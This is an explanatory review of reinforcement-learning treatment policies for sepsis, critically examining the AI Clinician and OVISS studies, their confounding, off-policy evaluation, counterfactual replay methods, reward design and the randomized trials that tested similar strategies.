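The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2018). They learned a policy from about 17,000 stays at one Boston hospital and tested it on about 79,000 stays at 128 other hospitals. The method had five steps:

1. Split up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour blocks, and describe each block by 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results.
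2. Sort the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, which serve as the states.
3. Divide the doses of fluid and of vasopressors into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. Count how often each action led from one state to another.
5. Award 100 points at the end if the patient survived and −100 if not, and calculate the policy with the highest expected total.

Using importance weighting, they estimated that the policy had a higher value than the doctors' treatment. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. In the second set of hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommended ones.

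The reward is the strongest part of this design because survival is close to what patients and doctors want. The weakest part is the claim that the recommended doses would increase survival.

### What the doctors saw

A causal diagram for these records needs at least the following arrows:

- recorded condition → treatment → next recorded condition → survival;
- recorded condition → next recorded condition;
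- unrecorded condition → treatment;
- unrecorded condition → next recorded condition and survival.

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues point out that the unrecorded condition creates a back-door path from treatment to survival, so aggressive treatment can look harmful even if it helps.

Two reviews of a later sepsis study name some of what such databases tend to lack. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* lists heart ultrasound, the patient's response to fluid and capillary refill time, which is how quickly colour returns to pressed skin. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, add antibiotics, bacterial cultures and whether doctors have brought the source of the infection under control. Each could plausibly affect both treatment and survival:

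| Missing information | Possible effect on treatment | Possible effect on survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart ultrasound shows a weak heart | Doctors give less fluid | The patient is more likely to die |
| Skin colour returns slowly | Doctors treat more aggressively | Poor blood flow damages organs |
| Surgeons have not drained an abscess | Blood pressure stays low, so doctors add vasopressors | The infection continues |
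| An attentive team gave antibiotics early | The same team also starts other treatments early | The infection responds sooner |

Summarizing the records into a state can hide even more information. Two patients may have the same blood pressure while one is improving and the other is getting worse. Murray and colleagues call it *state aliasing* when a model can't distinguish such situations. If doctors responded to the trend but the state leaves it out, the trend becomes a hidden confounder even though every measurement is in the database.

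### Why the favourable results were weak evidence

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses sepsis to show how such evaluations can mislead. It warns about how researchers summarize a patient's history, the variability of importance-weighted estimates, and confounding in simpler measures of success.

One of those simpler measures compares how patients fared when their doctors happened to agree with the policy and when they did not. In the hospital example where severity influenced treatment, this measure favors the policy "treat no one", even though that policy would lower the hospital's recovery rate from 64% to 55%. The policy agrees with the doctors for the 500 untreated patients, 70% of whom recovered, and disagrees for the 500 treated patients, 58% of whom recovered.

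The same weakness affects the AI Clinician's finding that mortality was lowest when doctors' treatment matched its recommendations. Doctors and a program agree more easily about patients who need little treatment, and those patients are also more likely to survive.

The importance-weighted estimate adjusts for recorded differences, but it relies on few patients. Even if the doctors' dose matched the recommended one in 80% of four-hour blocks, only about 180 stays in 10,000 would match on all 18 blocks. A common measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*:

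(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 180 patients have equal weights and everyone else has a weight of zero, it equals 180. It is smaller if those 180 patients' weights are unequal.

In *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), which Komorowski co-wrote, Gottesman and colleagues turned these concerns into questions for reviewers. Did the program have all the variables that influenced the doctors? What is the effective sample size? Will the policy behave as intended with new patients?

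Clinicians can also look for odd recommendations. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) simulated patients' stays under a sepsis policy of this kind and had clinicians compare them with what really happened. The policy tended to recommend high doses of vasopressors, and the model predicted that some patients would leave hospital without first coming off these drugs, which is clinically implausible. The researchers linked the high doses to small samples and found that the model was biased towards predicting discharge.

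Small samples could have this effect. Suppose that 70% of patients in some state survive whatever the dose, and that ten of the doses are rare, with five patients each. The chance that all five patients on a given rare dose survive is 0.7⁵, or 17%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is 84%. A learner that picks the dose with the best record will then usually pick a rare dose whose patients all survived by chance.

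One safety check mostly favoured the AI Clinician. In *Assuring the Safety of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022), Festor and colleagues, including some of its developers, defined four kinds of hazardous decision. The AI Clinician made fewer decisions of three of these kinds than doctors did, and the difference for the fourth was not significant. This is useful evidence about its behaviour, but doing better on four recognized hazards does not show that a policy saves lives.

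Namkoong and colleagues addressed the hidden causes directly by bounding the benefit of early antibiotics in a simulator. The bound tests whether a claimed benefit could hold under a given amount of confounding. It does not show which features a policy relies on, whether survival in the simulator is a good enough goal, or how strong the hidden factors are in a real hospital.

### Replaying one patient's stay

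An average can hide the cases that would worry a doctor most. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, therefore asked what would have happened to particular patients under a different policy. This is a hindsight question in Schulte and Poupart's sense. The method has three steps:

1. *Infer the unobserved factors.* Find values for the model's random factors that would have produced what happened, given what the doctors did.
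2. *Change the action.* Replace the doctors' decisions with the policy's.
3. *Recompute the outcome.* Run the model again with the same random factors.

Many sets of random factors usually fit one stay, so the program repeats the process and reports how often the patient survives. Deng and colleagues describe the same idea as two copies of the causal diagram, one for the real world and one for the imaginary world, joined by shared background variables.

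Oberst and Sontag intended the replay as a debugging tool and demonstrated it in a simulated sepsis environment. It picks out the stays where the policy's predicted result differs most from the real one, so that experts can read those patients' notes. If the model predicts that a patient who died would have gone home, the notes might show that the policy was better, or that the model lacks something important, such as the patient's blood sugar.

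The difficulty is the first step, because even a perfect experiment does not reveal how the random factors work. Suppose that a huge trial finds that 50% of patients survive without a drug and 60% survive with it. A patient who did not get the drug has died. Would it have saved them? Each of the models below divides 100 patients by how they would respond:

| Type of patient | Model A | Model B | Model C |
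| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survives either way | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Survives only with the drug | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Survives only without the drug | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Dies either way | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Chance that the drug would have saved the patient who died | 20% | 60% | 100% |

All three models predict 50 survivors without the drug and 60 with it, so no trial of the drug can distinguish them. They differ only in how the drug affects individual patients. In model A the drug harms no one, while in model C it kills 40 patients and saves 50.

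Oberst and Sontag choose among such models by assuming a particular form. If p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities of the possible next states, the next state is the one with the largest value of

log pⱼ + gⱼ

where each gⱼ is an independent random number from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. This *Gumbel-max* model reproduces the right probabilities. In the replay, the gⱼ stay the same while the new action changes the pⱼ.

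The form implies a property called *counterfactual stability*. If a patient died, and the new action would have multiplied the probability of death by at least as much as the probability of discharge, the replay cannot change the outcome from death to discharge. With two outcomes, this property implies model A's answer of 20%. This is reasonable if the drug never harms anyone, but doctors know that vasopressors can harm patients.

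With more than two outcomes, stability is no longer enough to give a single answer. Suppose the probabilities are these:

| | Discharged | Still in intensive care | Dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old action | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| New action | 40% | 40% | 20% |

For a patient who died under the old action, the Gumbel-max model gives a 21% chance of discharge under the new one. Other models with stability can give anything from 0% to 33%, and models without it can give anything from 0% to 100%. So the 21% figure comes from the choice of the Gumbel distribution, not from the data.

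*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) replaces the single answer with bounds. Lally and colleagues derive formulas for the lowest and highest probability of each counterfactual transition across all models that fit the data, then look for the policy that does best in the worst case. The formulas avoid the need to solve an optimization problem that grows exponentially with the number of states. Bellot and Dhir's 2026 network also estimates causal bounds, but they tested it only on systems much simpler than a stay in intensive care.

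Bounds reflect the uncertainty in a claim about one patient better than a single Gumbel-max replay does. But a range of 0% to 100% would be useless to a doctor, and the replay may still be a good way to decide which notes to read first. Neither method removes hidden confounding from the transition probabilities it starts with. A replay can therefore show that a policy's estimated benefit is implausible, but it can't establish that the benefit is real.

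### When to start vasopressin

A newer study addresses a narrower question about the use of two vasopressors. Doctors usually start with norepinephrine and may add vasopressin. According to Murray and colleagues, guidelines mention adding it when norepinephrine reaches 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min), but practice varies widely.

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, learned a rule for when to start vasopressin. The study, known as OVISS, developed the rule on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then evaluated it on 628 more patients from those hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

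Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the program decided whether to start vasopressin. Its inputs were fixed information such as age and 14 changing measurements, including blood pressure, the norepinephrine dose, lactate (a sign of poor blood supply) and the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. The learning method, *fitted Q-iteration*, repeatedly trains a model to predict the total future reward of each choice.

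In the outside hospitals, the rule differed a great deal from what doctors did:

| | Doctors | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Kalimouttou and colleagues used importance weighting to estimate that the rule would earn 31 more reward points than the doctors' treatment (95% interval 15 to 52). They also compared hours in which doctors followed the rule with hours in which they did not, after weighting the records to balance recorded differences. Following the rule was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

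The data from outside hospitals strengthen the evidence, because a pattern peculiar to the California records would probably not have reappeared in all three of the other databases. But if doctors everywhere respond to the same unrecorded signs, the same confounding will appear in those databases too.

Doctors also rarely started vasopressin when the rule recommended it. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule recommended it, only 338 (14%) started it in the recommended hour. The Bottom Line points out that the few matching records can get very large weights. Kalimouttou and colleagues limited the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but can bias it. Among the 628 held-out California patients, the interval for the difference in reward ran from −48 to 129, so that test could not show an improvement.

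Fitted Q-iteration can also recommend an action that doctors never took in a given state. The Bottom Line notes that OVISS included no penalty for such recommendations. This is a serious omission because the rule recommended treatment for 87% of patients, while doctors treated 31%.

### The checks for hidden causes

OVISS did more to look for confounding than the AI Clinician study had. The first check was an *E-value*, which measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be associated with both following the rule and dying to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio R above 1, it is

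E = R + √(R(R − 1))

The odds ratio here is below 1, so we first invert it, giving 1 / 0.81 = 1.23. Because deaths are common in these data, we then take the square root, a standard approximation for converting an odds ratio to a risk ratio, which gives R = 1.11 and the published E-value of 1.46. The same calculation for the end of the interval nearest to no effect, 0.91, gives 1.27, so a weaker factor could make the result non-significant.

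To create a false benefit, the unrecorded factor would have to make adherence to the rule more likely and death less likely, or the reverse. An attentive team that gives antibiotics early could do this. Kalimouttou and colleagues write instead that the factor would have to increase both adherence and mortality by more than 45%. A factor of 1.46 is plausible in intensive care, and Murray and colleagues conclude that relatively small unrecorded differences could influence the results.

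The second check added features of the hospitals and intensive care units. In the largest outside database, the odds ratio became 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01, which just includes 1, the value for no effect.

The third used negative controls. One was whether a death fell in an odd or an even time block, which had no significant association with following the rule (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). But a negative control outcome has to share the suspected confounders with the real outcome. Severe illness makes death more likely, but there is no obvious reason it would do so more in odd blocks than in even ones, so this control would probably have passed however strong the confounding was.

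The other control policy was to start vasopressin two hours after shock began, whatever the patient's condition. It also had no significant association with mortality (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This result is hard to interpret because a negative control exposure should have no effect, but early vasopressin is close to the treatment the study recommends. If starting early helps most patients, this policy should have helped too.

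Other analyses showed that the result depended on technical choices. Kalimouttou and colleagues set the hourly discount factor to 0.99, at which a reward 69 hours away counts half as much as an immediate one. With a factor of 0.95, which halves a reward's weight after about 14 hours, the odds ratio rose to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) and was no longer significant. The result also lost significance with two-hour steps. A real effect can lose significance in a noisier analysis, but a doctor would not expect these changes to matter.

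The comparison with simpler rules is also largely inconclusive. OVISS beat rules such as waiting until norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, but Murray and colleagues object that these are not clinically relevant and suggest thresholds such as 0.25 µg/kg/min or six hours after shock began. Without a comparison against thresholds like these, we can't tell whether OVISS benefits from combining 14 measurements or simply from starting earlier.

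The physician Natalie Achamallah made a similar point in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*. In her view, OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

### What the rule responds to and what it earns

Kalimouttou and colleagues used SHAP importance scores to see which features drove the recommendations. The main ones were the time since shock began, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate. These are sensible features, but the scores do not show whether each one will mean the same thing in other settings.

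The norepinephrine dose illustrates the risk because it depends on local habits as well as how ill the patient is. Doctors in the California hospitals typically added vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.14 µg/kg/min, while those in the largest outside database waited until 0.6. A dose of 0.3 could therefore indicate a very ill patient in one hospital and a routine case in another.

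Some hospitals record norepinephrine doses by the weight of the drug itself, and others by the weight of the salt that contains it, which is about twice as much. If a policy were developed with one kind of record and used with the other, every norepinephrine dose in its input would be off by a factor of about two. Testing in several databases gives some protection against such failures, but OVISS did not report varying the features one at a time to see how the rule's recommendations change.

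The reward is more questionable than the AI Clinician's. The Bottom Line gives its values:

| Event | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Death | −20 |
| Each hour of survival | +1 |
| Lower SOFA score over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lower lactate over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure back to normal within four hours | +1 |
| Lower norepinephrine dose over the next four hours | +1 |

If we ignore the other rewards and discounting, a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours earns 24 points. A patient who dies in intensive care after 44 hours also earns 24 points (44 − 20). A quick recovery can earn less than a slow one because the hourly points stop when the patient recovers or leaves intensive care.

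The causal diagram also shows a path from the decision to the reward that does not pass through survival. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, which allows doctors to reduce norepinephrine, and this reduction earns a point. The SOFA score also depends on the norepinephrine dose, so the same reduction can earn another three points. Training can therefore favor vasopressin even when it does not make the patient more likely to live.

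Murray and colleagues warn that these small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death. The reported gain of 31 points is consistent with that. About 41% of the outside patients died, so the penalty lowered the average score by 0.41 × 20, or about 8 points per patient. If the two figures are on the same scale, preventing every death would have added only about 8 of the 31 points by removing the penalty, and the rest must have come from the small rewards for extra hours and better measurements.

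Measuring deaths separately was therefore an important safeguard, and it provides the best evidence that the reward did not produce a completely misguided rule. But the association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues gave all the components of the reward equal weight. Murray and colleagues recommend the opposite test, using a reward in which nothing can outweigh death. Survival to discharge is also an incomplete goal, since the data did not include how well survivors could think or function later.

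### Randomized trials

Random assignment removes the arrows from the patient's unrecorded condition to the treatment. No randomized trial of the AI Clinician or the OVISS rule appears to have been published as of December 2026, but trials have tested simpler strategies that resemble their average recommendations.

The closest trial to a test of the AI Clinician's policy is CLOVERS, a 2023 trial in 1,563 American patients with low blood pressure caused by sepsis. It compared less fluid and earlier vasopressors with more fluid and later vasopressors. By day 90, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Shifting everyone's treatment in the direction the AI Clinician recommended did not produce a clear benefit.

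The VASSPR trial provides a closer test for OVISS. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which ran in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. It compared adding vasopressin when other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine with waiting until they reached 0.4. Each hospital started with a randomly assigned strategy and switched every month. Doctors could still depart from the strategy for individual patients.

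The OVISS rule's median of 0.20 lies between the two thresholds, and the higher threshold is close to the doctors' usual 0.37. According to Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026), the trial enrolled 3,959 adults and found no significant difference in 28-day survival. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the early strategy, but this had no significant effect on the main outcomes.

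The results for other outcomes also count against a broad benefit. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports that earlier vasopressin in VASSPR improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. In OVISS, by contrast, following the rule was associated with less than half the odds of needing a machine to replace the kidneys (odds ratio 0.47). An effect on the kidneys had some earlier support from the randomized VANISH trial. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes how patients in that trial started vasopressin fairly early and had less need of such machines.

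VASSPR is strong evidence against the simplest reading of OVISS, that starting vasopressin earlier in most patients saves many lives, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit. Peltan and colleagues planned for 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 27.6%. With 3,959 patients, the detectable difference falls to roughly 4 percentage points.

Suppose the early strategy really multiplied the odds of death by 0.81, but only in patients who reached the lower threshold. Peltan and colleagues expected these patients to make up about 70% of the total, and 40% of them to die under the later strategy. Mortality among these patients would fall to 35%, and mortality in the whole trial would fall by about 3.5 percentage points. The trial could have missed an effect of that size, especially if doctors often departed from the assigned strategy.

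VASSPR also did not test whether the OVISS rule chooses the right patients. Some patients may do better with early vasopressin and others with waiting, and a comparison of two fixed thresholds would average over them. An analyst could use the trial's records to help answer this question. For each patient who reached 0.1 µg/kg/min, the analyst could check whether the rule would start vasopressin then or wait, and then compare patients whose assigned strategy matched the rule with those whose strategy did not. Because the strategies were assigned at random, this comparison, unlike the one in OVISS, would not depend on what the doctors had noticed.

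Another trial may provide similar data. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a Cleveland Clinic pilot with a planned 300 patients, in which the electronic record system assigns early or standard treatment. The pilot mainly aims to show that the system can produce two groups that start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses. If it can, a hospital could use the same system to randomize patients between a learned rule and usual care.
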